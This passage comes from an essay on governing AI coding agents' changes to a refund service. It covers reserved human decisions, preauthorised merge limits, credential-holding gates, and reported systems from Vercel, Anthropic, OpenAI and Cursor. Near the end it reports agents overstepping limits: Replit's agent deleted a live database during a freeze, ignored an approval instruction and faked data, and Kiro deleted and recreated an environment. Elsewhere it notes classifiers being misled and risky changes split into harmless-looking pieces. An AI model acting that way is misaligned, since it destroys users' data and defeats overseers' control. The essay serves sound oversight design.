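She argues that if the machine does better, the law should sometimes require automation and even forbid human intervention. Aviation already has a similar rule, which lets aircraft fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. She also defends the California governor's vetoes of bills that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks, arguing that an operator's override could make the roads less safe.

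Her essay does not discuss software changes, but Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands gives her argument some support, because the classifier blocked far more of them than the testers did. If the shop had to choose between a classifier and a person to screen commands, requiring the person would probably make it less safe.

The argument has less force against a reserved acceptance decision. A truck operator can overrule the machine, but the head of payments can only refuse a change that has passed its checks. A refund change that fails its required checks stays blocked even if the head of payments carelessly approves it. The additional decision could still do harm by making the engineers who build the checks less careful, or by causing delay. If attackers are exploiting a fault in the login page on Friday evening, a repair that waits until Monday for the head of security leaves customers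 exposed all weekend. A reserved decision therefore needs a deputy who can act quickly.

Second, Lobel's first comparison assumes that people already agree on the desired outcomes. Everyone wants to keep aircraft apart, but there was no agreement on the odd cent until finance decided. Better performance can weaken the case for reserving a decision for a person when the reason is that a mistake would be serious. It doesn't change who may choose the shop's goals or loosen its controls, and a contract that requires a named person still does until somebody changes it.

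### What would justify removing a decision from the list?

The evidence has to address the ground on which the decision is there:

| Ground | Evidence that could remove it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the effect in time | A timed rehearsal that reverses the effect, or a delay that holds it back until someone has checked it |
| The effect falls on outsiders | A comparison on past changes with known outcomes, in which automated checks miss no more serious faults than the designated person does |
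| No criterion settles the trade | A criterion that the right person has approved and that settles nearly every recent case |
| The decision changes the rules | None for loosening a control; the team can exempt changes that only tighten one |
| A law or contract requires a person | A new law or contract, or legal advice that the old one does not apply |

The Claude Code team's process is the most detailed public example of moving decisions off a list reserved for people. At first, people reviewed everything. Over more than six months, the team identified files where automated review was catching every issue, and stopped requiring human review for them. After an incident, the team adds the pull requests that caused it to a test set for the automated reviewer. It reruns the whole set before adopting a new model, rather than assuming the new model will review as well as the old one.

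Proceeding file by file, with a memory of past failures, is a sound method, but the team has published no figures for it. "Every issue" can only mean every issue that somebody found. The number of known issues also needs to be large, since a reviewer that has caught all 30 of them could still be missing nearly one in ten issues overall. Anthropic's analysis of past incidents on claude.ai is less favorable. It covers a wider range of code, so it doesn't contradict the team's claim, but it is a reason not to extend that claim to other files.

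A long run of approvals is weak evidence of careful review, because the approver may have stopped reading. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, and warns that a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. Planting faults for the approver to catch, or later auditing what the approved changes did, could show whether the approvals were sound.

Decisions should also be able to return to the list, for example after a serious incident or a change in what the code affects. If the shop starts selling in Japan, a rounding rule that was settled for dollars needs to be reconsidered.

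### The shop's reserved decisions

For the refund service, the shop settles on seven:

| Reserved decision | Who decides | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| What customers get back, including who keeps an odd cent | The head of payments, after consulting finance | Trades interests |
| Putting a change to refund amounts into use, including any known defect | The head of payments | Nobody can undo payments in time |
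| Changing or deleting records of past refunds | The head of payments and the database administrator, both | Nobody can undo it in time |
| Changing how the tax report calculates its figures | The finance director | The law makes the company answer for them, and it has named the director |
| What the shop stores or logs about a customer's return | The privacy officer | Falls on outsiders |
| Sending a new kind of refund email to customers | The head of customer service | Nobody can undo it in time |
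| Loosening tests or protection settings, giving an agent access to live systems, or shortening this list | The head of engineering, with the head of payments if refunds are affected | Changes the rules |

The second entry covers the agent's rounding change, so the head of payments must still decide whether to accept the change, even though every required property now has passing evidence.

Most of the work that agents do on the refund service is not on the list. No one named on the list has to approve a clearer code comment, an extra test, or a correction to "recieved" in an existing email. A faster database query also stays off the list if every refund remains the same to the cent, though someone still has to decide what evidence would show that the refunds are unchanged.

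## What can be authorised in advance, and within what limits?

Suppose the agent finds a faster way for the refund service to look up an order. Every refund stays the same to the cent, so the change involves no reserved decision, but someone still has to accept it. The head of payments could accept all changes of this kind in advance by setting a preauthorised limit, which is a boundary within which a change may take effect without a new human decision.

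### Two precedents

ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, calls a preauthorised change a "standard change". *Change Enablement*, a summary from the university Metro State, describes standard changes as routine, low-risk changes that follow a documented procedure and need no new assessment each time. An earlier version, *Change Management*, adds that a defined event triggers the change and that the tasks are already proven. Atlassian, which sells software for managing such changes, gives the example of replacing a failing router with an identical working one. The organisation replacing the router assessed the risk when it approved the procedure, so it doesn't repeat the assessment for each replacement.

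This precedent only partly fits an agent's work. Replacing a router is much the same job each time, but a query that an agent rewrites to run faster is new code that nobody has run before.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a closer model. It can authorise a manufacturer's changes to a medical device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. For devices that use AI, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. In the version this guidance replaced, the FDA (2024) specified that the method includes acceptance criteria set beforehand. It also allowed plans to cover software that updates itself without a person's involvement in each update.

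Suppose a manufacturer sells software that marks possible fractures on X-rays. Its plan might let it retrain the software on images from a new scanner, as long as the new version still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set. The plan would not cover a version that finds 94%, or a version for children. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that a manufacturer can document a listed change internally if it follows the plan exactly. For any other change, the manufacturer has to apply the FDA's ordinary rules on modified devices.

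Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, the FDA may approve a predetermined change control plan if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on those changes to make the device safe or effective. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* quotes an FDA draft that would also limit plans to "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated".

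### Why this differs from self-approval

A preauthorised limit is a human decision about a class of changes. The head of payments chooses the class and the evidence required, accepts the remaining risk, and is accountable for every change that goes live under the limit, including those nobody reads. The agent writes the code but has no part in setting the conditions.

That distinction weakens if the agent decides whether its own change meets the conditions. GitHub lets automations work this way on issues, the tickets in which teams track their work. According to GitHub's *About automation rationale and approvals*, the automation rates its confidence in each action, and actions at or above the team's chosen threshold take effect automatically. This is tolerable for sorting tickets but would be a poor test for code, because an agent that has misread a request may be as confident as one that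 has understood it.

A mechanical rule doesn't rely on the agent's judgement, so an agent can't get a change approved by arguing that it is safe. WordPress VIP's *Auto approvals* describes a bot that approves a pull request if it changes only comments or spacing in the site's PHP code, or only certain types of file, such as images and style sheets. But the permitted types include .json, which many programs use for settings, and a one-character edit to a settings file could change every refund.

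### The parts of a limit

A limit needs at least eight parts:

| Part | What it settles | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible class | Which changes may pass, described by their effect as well as their location | A "small clean-up" changes what customers receive |
| Excluded files and actions | What no change in the class may touch | A speed fix also edits the test that measures speed |
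| Required checks | What evidence each change needs, and from which source | The agent's own tests decide |
| Size | The largest single change | A 4,000-line rewrite passes as a clean-up |
| Total volume | How many changes may pass in a period, and how much they may alter together | Hundreds of changes go live before the first fault comes to light |
| Stop condition | Which events suspend the limit | The agent keeps merging during an outage |
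| Expiry | When the limit lapses unless someone renews it | The limit outlasts the conditions that justified it |
| Owner | Who set the limit and answers for it | Nobody reads the audit results |

The code-hosting platform should enforce the exclusions wherever it can. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a setting that can require, for example, two reviews from the security team for any change to authentication files. An AI reviewer's assessment that such a change is harmless can't replace those two reviews.

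### Checking the limit at the moment of effect

A written limit achieves little if the agent can merge without meeting it. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose giving the credential for an irreversible action, such as a merge, only to a separate program called a commit adapter. The agent can request a merge but cannot perform one. Before acting, the adapter looks for a recorded decision from a person, an earlier decision that the system can reuse, or an automation rule. It then checks four conditions:

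1. The work passed through the approval step required for the route it took.
2. The decision used the policy version and the history of earlier decisions that the system fixed when the transaction began.
3. The code about to merge is exactly the code that the decision covers.
4. A reused decision comes from an equivalent case and a reviewer who still has the necessary authority, or an automation rule has passed its declared checks.

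If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the merge. At Bashi AI, six merges relied on approvals for earlier versions, and the third condition would have stopped them if Manji's agents had not held his login.

Withholding the credential is therefore essential, but hard to do with ordinary tools. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's own credentials. They suggest credentials that expire quickly and work for only one action, or a network rule that stops the agent from contacting the merge service directly. They leave each company to ensure that no other route exists.

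An automation rule must also declare:

- the group of cases it covers
- what its checks examine
- which failures the checks cannot detect
- how to reverse the result

For example, a rule might let documentation changes merge if they touch only listed files and pass every check, but exclude anything that touches login code or deployment scripts. The third declaration is probably the most useful, because passing checks don't show what they missed. For the shop's faster queries, that would include how the service performs on the busiest shopping day of the year.

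To test the design, Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 recorded cases of people reviewing agents' code, machine translations and writing suggestions. They counted how many reviews the system would have skipped by reusing earlier decisions or applying automation rules, and how often its decision would have differed from the person's:

| Recorded cases | Reviews skipped | Skipped reviews in which the person had decided differently |
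|---|---|---|
| 33,056 pull requests from agents | 8.5% | About 1% |
| 236,532 translated passages | 25.0% | About 42% |
| 1,447 writing suggestions | 72.0% | About 38% |

For pull requests, a narrow rule about documentation closely matched people's decisions but saved few reviews. The translation rule looked equally cautious, exempting short passages from low-risk subjects from review if they passed checks of structure and specialist terms, but people had decided differently on roughly 63% of the passages it added to those exempted. Only about 14% of all the translation disagreements could be classified. In most of those, people had smoothed awkward wording or moved phrases, which the rule's checks didn't cover.

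These tests show that the necessary records can exist, but they don't show that the design makes merging safer. No company ran it, and the public data contained no proof of the reviewers' authority. The part that detects missing approval steps made no mistakes on 999 plans, but the researchers had written the plans and planted the faults. The researchers also measured disagreement with people, who may have approved faulty work. Even a perfect adapter confirms only that a valid decision exists, and that decision may be bad.

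### Vercel's experiment with unreviewed merges

Vercel, a web hosting company, has tried preauthorised merging in daily use. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a repository that contains the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards, and receives over 400 pull requests a week. People used to approve every pull request, but they approved more than half without a comment and 18% in under five minutes.

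At Vercel, an AI model now labels each pull request high or low risk based on its diff, title and description. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure count as high risk and need a person's approval. Styling, documentation, tests and features that are switched off count as low risk, and Vercel's agent approves them. The model has to quote lines from the diff before it chooses a label. Two mechanical rules override the label by requiring a person to approve any change to 100 or more files and any change to files with designated owners.

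Vercel introduced the system in stages. At first the model's labels had no effect, and the team spent about three weeks adjusting the model's instructions. Engineers then saw the labels and could dispute them. The agent's approvals counted only in the third stage. Vercel had decided beforehand to end the experiment if the share of merged changes that engineers later reverted exceeded 5.1% (three times the usual rate), if rollbacks of deployments tripled, or if the team turned against it. The system never automatically approves pull requests from first-time contributors, and it sends a change to a person if the model fails to give a valid answer.

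The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that a person reviewed anyway. Reviewers' workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5, and large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. The only rollback linked to an incident came from a change that the model had labelled high risk and a person had approved.

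This is encouraging, but Vercel chose the measures and reported its own results. The two low-risk groups are hard to compare because engineers decided which changes to send for review and may have sent the ones that worried them. A count of reverts also misses faults that nobody noticed or that someone repaired with a later change. More merges now happen in the evening and at weekends, when fewer people may be around to notice a problem.

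The headline figure of 58% is also unclear. By Vercel's counts, 671 of 1,184 low-risk changes (57%) skipped review, so the share of all pull requests that did so should have been lower over the same period. The 58% may cover only low-risk changes or come from a later date.

The classifier labelled 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk. The rest, some of which may have been harmless, could merge unread unless another rule caught them. Vercel argues that a successful attack on the classifier would at worst get one low-risk change approved. That seems too optimistic, because an attacker would want to trick the model into labelling a high-risk change as low risk. The rule about files with designated owners is the better defence, if the list of files is complete.

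### How products decide, and when they ask a person

Copilot and Cursor can both approve finished changes. On GitHub, organisation and repository administrators can turn on Copilot approvals, while enterprise administrators can only keep them off everywhere or leave the choice to organisations. Repository administrators can also restrict approvals to chosen files, within which Copilot decides whether to approve a change.

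Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* describes a different approach, in which the team sets the highest risk level that the agent may approve. Teams can also write approval policies for particular folders that override the general risk threshold. If a pull request edits one of these policies, the agent applies the version from before the edit or requires human review, so it can't approve a change under a rule that the same change loosened.

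Some of Cursor's other settings need care. By default, a finished run reports a successful check even if the agent declined to approve the change, so a team that made this check its only gate would let declined changes through. If another AI reviewer skipped the latest commit, the agent decides without that reviewer's findings. On Cursor's Team plans, every team member can edit the set-up, so an engineer could raise the risk threshold shortly before submitting a change.

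Claude Code's auto mode and OpenAI's auto-review make smaller decisions about actions during the work, but their ways of handing control back to a person could also suit decisions about finished changes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode allows file reads and edits inside the project without a special check and uses a classifier to judge riskier actions. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. Vercel's classifier is less protected from such influence because it reads the change's title and description, which the agent may have written.

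When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and refers the decision to a person, or ends the session if it is running unattended. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

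OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment, and a separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went outside with the reviewer's approval | 713 |
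| Blocked, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Blocked, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

The reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Codex also stops after repeated refusals. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead the reviewer and warn that it offers no guarantees, especially against a model that hides its intentions.

Even satisfied users still review some actions themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, describes engineers at two of the firms who personally approve messages to other people. An engineer at the third checks every step when working on live infrastructure.

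### When does automation cost less than a decision?

Automating a class of changes makes sense when the extra expected loss is smaller than the cost of having a person decide. Let *p* be the chance that a change still contains a serious fault after the automated checks, *d* the share of those faults that the person would catch, *L* the loss from one fault, and *C* the cost of the decision. Automate if:

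*p* × *d* × *L* < *C*

Faults that the person would miss do not count, because they go live either way. Suppose a decision takes 20 minutes and costs the shop $30. With invented figures, the comparison is:

| Class | *p* | *d* | *L* | Extra expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster queries that leave refunds unchanged | 1 in 200 | 40% | $3,000 | $6 per change | Automate |
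| Changes to refund amounts | 1 in 40 | 20% | $50,000 | $250 per change | Keep the human decision |

*L* has to include harm to customers as well as the shop's own costs, or the shop will automate decisions when customers bear the losses. *C* should include the cost of waiting, which may be the larger part. The calculation suits only losses that the shop could absorb, and it doesn't apply to decisions that only a certain person is authorised to make.

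Careless review makes the formula easier to satisfy. If reviewers approve everything unread, *d* is close to zero and almost any class of changes passes. Vercel made this argument when it called mandatory review "theater". It is a fair reason to stop reviewing styling changes, but for payment code a company should first ask whether giving reviewers fewer changes and better evidence would raise *d*.

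### What a clean record can show

The shop has only guessed that one faster query in 200 contains a serious fault. To learn more, it could have someone examine a number of these changes thoroughly after they merge. Suppose the auditor examines *n* changes and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

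(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Audits without a failure | Highest failure rate still consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 120 | About 2.5% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 600 | About 0.5% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

Finding no failures in 300 audits supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, but no stronger claim. One failure in the 300 would raise this upper bound to about 1.6%.

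The two calculations together give the number of audits the shop needs. For faster queries, automation breaks even when *p* is 2.5%, since 2.5% × 40% × $3,000 is $30. The shop needs about 120 clean audits before automation looks worthwhile even on the pessimistic reading. For changes to refund amounts, the break-even rate is 0.3%, which would take 1,000 clean audits, more than a shop that changes its refund rules a few times a year will ever collect.

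The bound assumes that the auditor finds every failure. If the auditor finds only half of them, the bound doubles. The audited changes also have to be a random sample of those the limit will cover, since auditing 300 spelling corrections does not measure how often changes to queries fail. Vercel's 671 changes without a revert give a bound of about 0.45% by this rule, or 0.6% by the formula Vercel used. Both figures are bounds on the rate of reverts, and would apply to the rate of faults only if someone had audited the changes.

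### How small changes add up

A low failure rate can still produce many failures. If 58% of Vercel's 400 weekly pull requests merge without review, 232 changes go unreviewed each week. A failure rate of 0.45%, the highest rate consistent with its record, would mean about one failure a week. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a typical failure does, so the limits need to cap the number of changes merged without review as well as the size of each change.

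Small effects can also add up, even when every change meets its limit. Suppose the shop lets a change through if it raises the refund service's computing bill by no more than 1%. After 70 such changes, the bill could double. To prevent this, the shop can compare each new version with the last one a person accepted, instead of the version just before it. US law has a similar safeguard for medical devices. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one, it must use the version the FDA cleared, not one changed later under a plan.

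A large change can also arrive in harmless-looking pieces. Suppose an agent submits three pull requests:

1. The first adds unused code that pays refunds as store credit instead of money.
2. The second adds a setting for this option and leaves it switched off.
3. The third changes the setting from "off" to "on".

The first two changes affect no customer, and the third alters one word, but together they stop the shop from paying refunds in money. A limit based on size would allow all three. Comparing refunds before and after each change would catch the third, unless somebody flips the switch in an online dashboard without a pull request. Limits that allow switched-off features, as Vercel's does, therefore need a separate decision about switching them on.

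Agents can also repeat one mistake many times. If the agent is wrong about how the database stores cancelled orders, it may write the same fault into 30 queries in one evening. A cap of four changes a day limits the damage. If the fault takes three days to show, the engineers have at most 12 changes to examine.

### Widening and shrinking a limit

The shop could start with a narrow limit and widen it as audit results come in. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) proposes a formal version with five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the agent only proposes code and a person applies every change. At the highest, the agent merges and deploys within a policy that people set. An agent earns a level for one class of task at a time by meeting set targets. It loses that level automatically if its results fall below the targets, for example after a model upgrade.

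Nobody has tested these levels in practice. Khan and Kumar K S base the proposal on 45 sessions from one developer, in which an estimated 23.4% of the episodes where an agent edited code ended with no check after the last edit. Of the 322 to-do items the agent marked complete after editing, only 42.2% had any check between the edit and the completion mark, compared with a proposed target of at least 95% for the second-highest level. Their prototype detects whether a check ran but not whether it passed, so it cannot yet be used to decide which agents qualify for the upper levels. Granting and withdrawing autonomy separately for each class of task is still sensible, because an agent's skill at writing queries is weak evidence of its skill at changing payment rules.

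Limits on advance authorisation should be easier to tighten than to widen. Software can suspend an authorisation as soon as something goes wrong, since a false alarm only means that people have to make some extra decisions. Widening a limit loosens a control, so the control's owner should decide whether to do it after reading the audits. After a failure, the owner also needs to know why the checks missed it. If the checks could not have detected it, the team has to add a check or narrow the class of work authorised in advance before restarting, because a month without further failures would not fix the checks.

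A change of model is harder to handle. The 120 clean audits are evidence about the agent that wrote those changes, and a new model may make different mistakes. At 20 changes a week, collecting another 120 audits takes six weeks. If the vendor replaced the model every two months, the shop would be collecting audits for a new model most of the time.

The shop could keep the old model for preauthorised work while it remains available, or test the new one on past tasks with known answers. It could also rely more on checks that work the same way whoever wrote the code. A comparison of 50,000 refunds is just as informative for the new model's query as for the old one's. The new model could still make kinds of mistake that the comparison can't reveal, so the shop would still need some fresh audits.

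### The shop's limit

The shop's first limit covers only changes that speed up order queries. The head of payments sets it, and the head of engineering must agree, because letting changes merge without a person's approval loosens a protection setting.

| Part | Limit for faster queries in the refund service |
|---|---|
| Eligible class | Changes to how the service looks up orders that leave every refund the same to the cent |
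| Excluded files and actions | Refund rules, tax code, past refunds, customer emails, what the shop stores or logs about customers, outside packages, tests, workflow files, protection settings and this limit |
| Required checks | The hidden tests pass, both versions give identical results for last month's 50,000 refunds, and a 500-item order takes under 200 milliseconds |
| What the checks cannot detect | Faults in kinds of order that did not occur last month, and slowdowns on the busiest days |
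| Size | At most 100 changed lines in five files |
| Total volume | Four changes a day and 20 a week. The computing bill stays within 5% of its level for the last version a person accepted. |
| Stop condition | A wrong refund, an open incident, three failed changes in a row, or a new model |
| How to reverse a change | Restore the previous version, which takes about ten minutes |
| Expiry | After three months, or when the shop starts selling in another currency |
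| Owner | The head of payments |

For the first 120 changes, the gate only records what it would have done. An engineer who did not start the agent accepts each change, and the shop audits all of them. If every audit is clean, the gate starts merging changes by itself, and the shop audits one in four, chosen at random. The gate holds the only credential that can merge these changes, and the agent can't edit its settings.

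Some weeks later, the agent submits a faster query at two in the morning. It changes 40 lines, every refund matches, and the gate merges it. An hour later, the agent submits another that is faster still but also tidies the function that rounds refunds, so the gate leaves it for a person.

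## What happens when a change does not fit the rules?

At three in the morning, the gate left the agent's second query unmerged because it also changed the function that rounds refunds. The shop needs an exception path, which is a procedure for changes that don't fit the rules. It should set out who will review such a change, how soon, and what happens if nobody does. The shop should write this procedure before the first exception, because once a change is waiting, somebody will be eager to release it.

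### Five kinds of exception

A failed test and an absent manager both hold up a change, but they call for different people and different deadlines. The shop separates five cases:

| Case | Default state | Who decides | Time allowed | What the shop records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change fails a criterion | Unmerged; the agent may keep trying | The head of payments, who can ask for a repair, revise the criterion, or consider a waiver with the head of engineering | Two working days, then the pull request closes | The failed result, the choice and the reason |
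| Evidence is missing or contradictory | Unmerged; the summary reads "missing" or "disputed" | The owner of the check explains the problem, then the head of payments decides | Three working days, then the pull request closes | Every result, including failures, and the explanation |
| The task has outgrown its scope | The agent stops; its work stays on the branch | The head of payments, who can split the work or approve a new outcome statement | One working day, then the pull request closes | What the agent wanted to add, and why |
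| The accepting person is absent | Unmerged | The deputy, after four working hours | One more working day, then the chief executive appoints a stand-in | Whom the system asked, when, and who answered |
| An emergency cannot wait | Refunds paused, or the previous version restored | The head of payments or the deputy, whichever is on call | 30 minutes, then the chief executive | The harm, the postponed checks and the time of each step |

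These time limits are invented, and another company might reasonably double them. When a limit expires, the request closes or moves to another person, and the change stays out of use either way.

Unlike a failed criterion, missing evidence provides no information about the code. If finance hasn't sent its comparison of the tax reports, the head of payments' confidence in the figures can't replace it.

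The 3 a.m. query change is an example of a change that outgrew its scope. An engineer can have the agent split it, sending the faster lookup back to the gate and the tidied rounding function to the head of payments. Claude Code's auto mode hands control back to a person after repeated blocks, but the shop's gate does so after a single edit outside the limit.

### Why silence is never approval

The Aerospace Corporation's *CM-3(1)* reproduces a NIST control that requires automated tools to prohibit changes until the designated approvals arrive and to highlight any proposed change that nobody has approved or rejected within a set period. The tools therefore flag an overdue request but continue to block the change until it is approved. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Configuration Management (CM) Standard* (2025) applies this control to the department's high-impact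 systems.

Silence is not enough to count as a decision, because it doesn't show whether the head of payments agreed with the summary or never read it. If silence counted as approval, an engineer could also get a doubtful change through by submitting it during a busy week, and agents can submit enough changes to make any week busy. A preauthorised limit also lets changes go live without a reply, but the head of payments made that decision beforehand.

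Wrongly holding back a change is usually easier to correct than wrongly releasing one. The shop can release a sound refund rule on Monday instead of Friday, but it can't easily recover money from customers it has overpaid. This assumes that the old version is tolerable. If attackers are exploiting a fault in the old code, keeping it in place may be more dangerous than releasing the change, so emergencies need a different default.

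### What waiting costs, and how to reduce it

The drawback of this default is delay. The Department of Education's change board has to meet only once a month, so a request that just missed a meeting could wait several weeks if the board kept to that minimum. The standard lets the board approve an alternate to fill its role.

Having a deputy greatly reduces the number of days when no one can decide. As a rough example, suppose the head of payments is away for 25 of the year's 250 working days. Without a deputy, decisions on refund changes stop on all 25. If the deputy is away equally often and their absences are independent, both are away on only about 2.5 days a year (10% × 10% × 250). Real absences cluster around holidays, so the two should agree not to be away together. The deputy needs the same evidence and the same power to refuse, and must approve under their own name.

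Agents can also make preparing a decision faster. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning at Kiro, Amazon's coding-agent product. Within 14 minutes, an agent had written a diagnosis and recommended a next step. The on-call engineer read it and typed a one-sentence decision. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the division of work is sensible because the agent saved the engineer time without taking over the decision.

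### What a sound waiver contains

Sometimes the right response to a failed requirement is to let the change through anyway. Suppose the shop's security scan finds a published fault in an outside package that the refund form uses. The fault is in a function for printing PDFs, which the form never calls, and the publisher expects to repair it within two weeks. Meanwhile, the scan blocks a change that only makes the form's text larger. The shop could issue a waiver:

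| Part | The shop's waiver |
|---|---|
| One requirement | The security scan must report no known faults |
| One change | Commit 7c3e, which enlarges the text on the refund form |
| Reason | The form never calls the faulty function |
| Compensating measures | Engineers disable the PDF function and set an alarm for any attempt to call it |
| Expiry date | 14 days after approval |
| Requester | The engineer who started the agent |
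| Approver | The head of engineering, on the advice of the head of security |

Each part of the waiver keeps it from covering more than its approver considered. If the waiver named "the refund form" instead of one commit, it would also cover next week's change, which might start printing PDFs. The agent can draft the reason, but it must not approve the waiver, for the same reasons it may not accept its own code. The engineer who asks for the waiver shouldn't approve it either, because they want the change released.

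Organisations most easily leave out the expiry date. The U.S. Department of Education requires a justification for each exception, compensating controls where they apply, and approval from its chief information security officer, but its rules on exceptions set no expiry date. Expiry also needs a consequence, because the change is already live by then. At the shop, the gate blocks all further changes to the refund form from the fifteenth day until the scan passes or the head of engineering approves a new waiver. If the shop keeps waiving the same requirement, it should revise the requirement.

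### Approval "on condition"

People often try to grant a waiver informally by approving a change with a condition attached. This fails because the gate counts the approval regardless of any condition in the comment. Two changes at Bashi AI merged this way without the fix their approver had asked for.

Accepting a change on conditions can work if the process checks that the conditions are met. NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2021) allows a change board to require extra controls for a change that is necessary but weakens security. Someone must later verify that the change went in correctly before the request can be closed. On GitHub, the head of payments can get a similar effect by requesting changes, or by having an engineer turn the condition into a required check. A condition that applies after release, such as watching gift-card refunds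 for a week, belongs in a waiver with an owner and a date.

### Emergency changes

NIST accepts that some changes can't wait for the full process, but says organisations must still control them. It says organisations should write instructions for these changes in advance, with faster reviews and approvals, and analyse the security impact afterwards. The Department of Education also requires an independent risk assessment if an emergency change turns out to be a major one, such as a move to a different cloud provider.

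Suppose customers discover on a Saturday that pressing "refund" twice pays them twice. The on-call engineer pauses refunds at once, which the shop allows without anyone's approval because a pause is easy to reverse. That stops the loss, and the repair may then be able to wait for the ordinary process. If it can't, because thousands of customers are waiting for their money, the emergency route begins:

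1. The head of payments or the deputy, whichever is on call, declares the emergency and names the harm.
2. The agent may write the repair, but an engineer who didn't start it reads the code.
3. The hidden tests and the comparison with last month's 50,000 refunds still run. Finance's tax comparison and the full set of timing runs can wait.
4. The person on call accepts that exact commit, and the gate merges it without anyone switching off its protection.
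5. Within two working days, the team completes the postponed checks, and the head of payments decides whether to keep, repair or reverse the change.

The shop should postpone the slowest checks, not the ones that guard against the worst harm. It should also set its own deadline for the review. Under NIST's guide, the change board should review unscheduled changes "as soon as is practical", but a busy team may never find a practical moment. At Bashi AI, four of the merges that broke the company's rule never received approval afterwards.

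### When the exception becomes routine

The shop counts every use of the emergency route because frequent use often means a rule is badly set. Suppose it releases 60 refund changes in a quarter and 12 of them use the emergency route. If nine of those 12 postponed finance's tax comparison, which takes a whole morning, the shop is probably requiring a slow check for changes it needs quickly. Finance could automate the comparison, or the shop could require it only for changes to code that the tax report uses.

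Even if all nine changes later passed the comparison, that would not be enough reason to drop it. Nine clean results are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%, by the same calculation the shop used for its audits. If one of the nine had failed, the shop would have learned that the emergency route was releasing faults.

A count of zero can be a bad sign too, because people may be bypassing the process. NIST lists causes of unauthorised changes, including attacks, mistakes, people who don't know about the process and people who think it doesn't apply to them. It recommends analysing such changes for signs that the process is at fault. The Department of Education's standard includes a review for unauthorised changes at least twice a year. The shop can find them by comparing the code in use with the list of accepted commits.

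### Replit's code freeze

Written rules for exceptions don't help if the agent can act without following them. In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it erased his live database. According to Fortune (2025), this happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system is supposed to change. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked at empty query results and violated an instruction not to proceed without human approval. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but Lemkin's posts also describe the instruction.

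No mechanism enforced the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that Lemkin tried to impose a freeze again two days after the deletion and concluded that nobody could enforce one on such a platform. He wrote that the agent broke the new freeze seconds after he posted that conclusion. He also said he had told the agent eleven times, in capitals, "not to do this". @IT takes the quotation to refer to the deletion, but The Register reports it next to his complaint about a database of 4,000 invented people.

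Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and did not blame the user. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode for planning without changing the code.

The default rule failed. Lemkin had stated that nothing should take effect without his approval, but the agent still had the access it needed to act without it. The agent should also have treated the empty query results as contradictory evidence, which calls for it to stop and ask. To enforce a freeze, the platform has to withdraw the agent's write access to the live database and let only a designated person restore that access.

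### The AWS outage linked to Kiro

The facts of the second incident are in dispute. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. They said that in mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let the AI coding tool Kiro make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that Kiro had the same permissions as its operator, and that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

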